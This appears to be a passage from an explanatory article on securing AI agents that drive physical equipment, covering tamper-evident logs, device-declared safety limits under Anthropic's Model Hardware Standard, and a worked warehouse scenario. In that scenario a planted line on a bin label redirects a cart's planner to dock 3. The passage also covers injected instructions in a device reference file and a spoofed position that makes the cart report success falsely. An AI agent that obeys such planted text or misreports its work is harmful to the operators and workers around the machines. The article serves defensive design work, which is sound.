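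All of this depends on a good log. Strands records every physical command sent through the mesh tool, along with approvals, refusals and requests that failed a check or exceeded a rate limit. Its emergency stop writes to a tamper-evident log, according to Strands Labs. AuthGuard-R makes tampering visible by linking its records:

Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁, record *i*).

H is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so altering an old record changes all the later fingerprints. An attacker who controls the storage could still delete the whole log or build a new chain. The builder can detect this by regularly saving the latest fingerprint on another machine. The log can't stop the cart from leaving, but it can show which label caused it to leave.

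### Limits that devices declare themselves

So far, each builder has to work out safe limits for each machine, but with the Model Hardware Standard, the limits would come with the device. Anthropic has opened a preview of the standard to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers.

Each device gets a driver, software that accepts simple commands to read or write a value, such as a temperature. Users add facts that the code doesn't reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm, in ordinary language. The driver then produces a reference file for agents that lists what the device can measure, what they can adjust, and which safety limits apply. Agents inherit these limits by default, according to Strands Agents. The limits include interlocks, which block an action until a condition is met, such as a guard door being shut. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of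 a manufacturer that limits the speeds and angles an AI may use with a heavy arm.

This arrangement helps because the manufacturer usually knows the arm better than the packing team does, and because the same limits apply whichever model controls it. The limits could also cover commands that a person can't check one by one. An agent using the standard can write a script that chains many commands, so that devices run without further reasoning by the model. An operator might approve that script once without reading every line, but a driver that enforces its limits would check each command.

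However, the planner reads the descriptions in the reference file as text, so anybody who can edit them can inject instructions there too. The file's limits are a safeguard only if software or hardware enforces them after the planner makes its request. Anthropic writes that limits "will be enforced", but its announcement reports no tests against an attacker and doesn't explain how the enforcement works. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* asks how organisations will authenticate agents, restrict their permissions and monitor their commands.

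Anthropic plans to develop further safety evaluations with its partners before it releases the standard as open source. MBF Bioscience, which makes software for laser-scanning microscopes, is one of the partners testing how agents work within declared bounds. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. At Genentech, researchers had to explain to Claude that errors were coming from foam in the samples, not a software bug.

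A file that limits a robot arm's speed to protect people may count as a regulated safety component in the EU. TNW points out that the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, covers AI-based safety functions.

Even a perfectly enforced device limit doesn't check whether an action fits the job. The cart's driver can cap its speed on the way to dock 3, but it can't detect that the bin should go to the packing cell instead.

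### One label in the packing cell

Suppose the operator signs a mission for the cart to find the brass fittings in bin 12, 14 or 16 and take them to the packing cell by 15:00. Somebody has added a line to the label on bin 14 claiming that the cell is closed and that full bins go to dock 3. The planner treats this as true and requests to drive to dock 3.

| Control | Effect on the request |
|---|---|
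| Tool limits | None, because the cart needs its driving tool |
| Device limits and safety check | None, because the aisle is clear and the speed is normal |
| Signed mission | Rejects the trip, because dock 3 isn't on it |
| Human approval | Shows the operator the new destination and a photo of the label, and the operator refuses |
| Rate limit | None, because refused requests don't count towards it |
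| Log | Keeps the photo, the request and the refusal, so that staff can find and remove the label |
| Stop button | Stops the cart if it moves anyway |

The signed mission provides most of the protection here. With only the default Strands gate, the cart could drive to dock 3 without approval, because moving its own wheels isn't a mesh command. If it delivered the fittings first and made the extra trip afterwards, the order would still show as complete.

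The mission check fails if someone also shifts the cart's estimated position so that dock 3 appears to be the packing cell. The cart would then leave the bin in the wrong place and report success. The arm would still not start, because the sensor in its fixture would detect no bin.

A false label is a simpler attack and could get further. Suppose bin 16 holds solvent, and somebody covers its label with one for "brass fittings". Bin 16 is on the mission, the route is correct and every movement is safe, so software would have no basis for rejecting anything or asking the operator, and the cart would bring the solvent to the arm. A scale under the fixture could catch the mistake if the two bins differ enough in weight, because its reading doesn't depend on the label.
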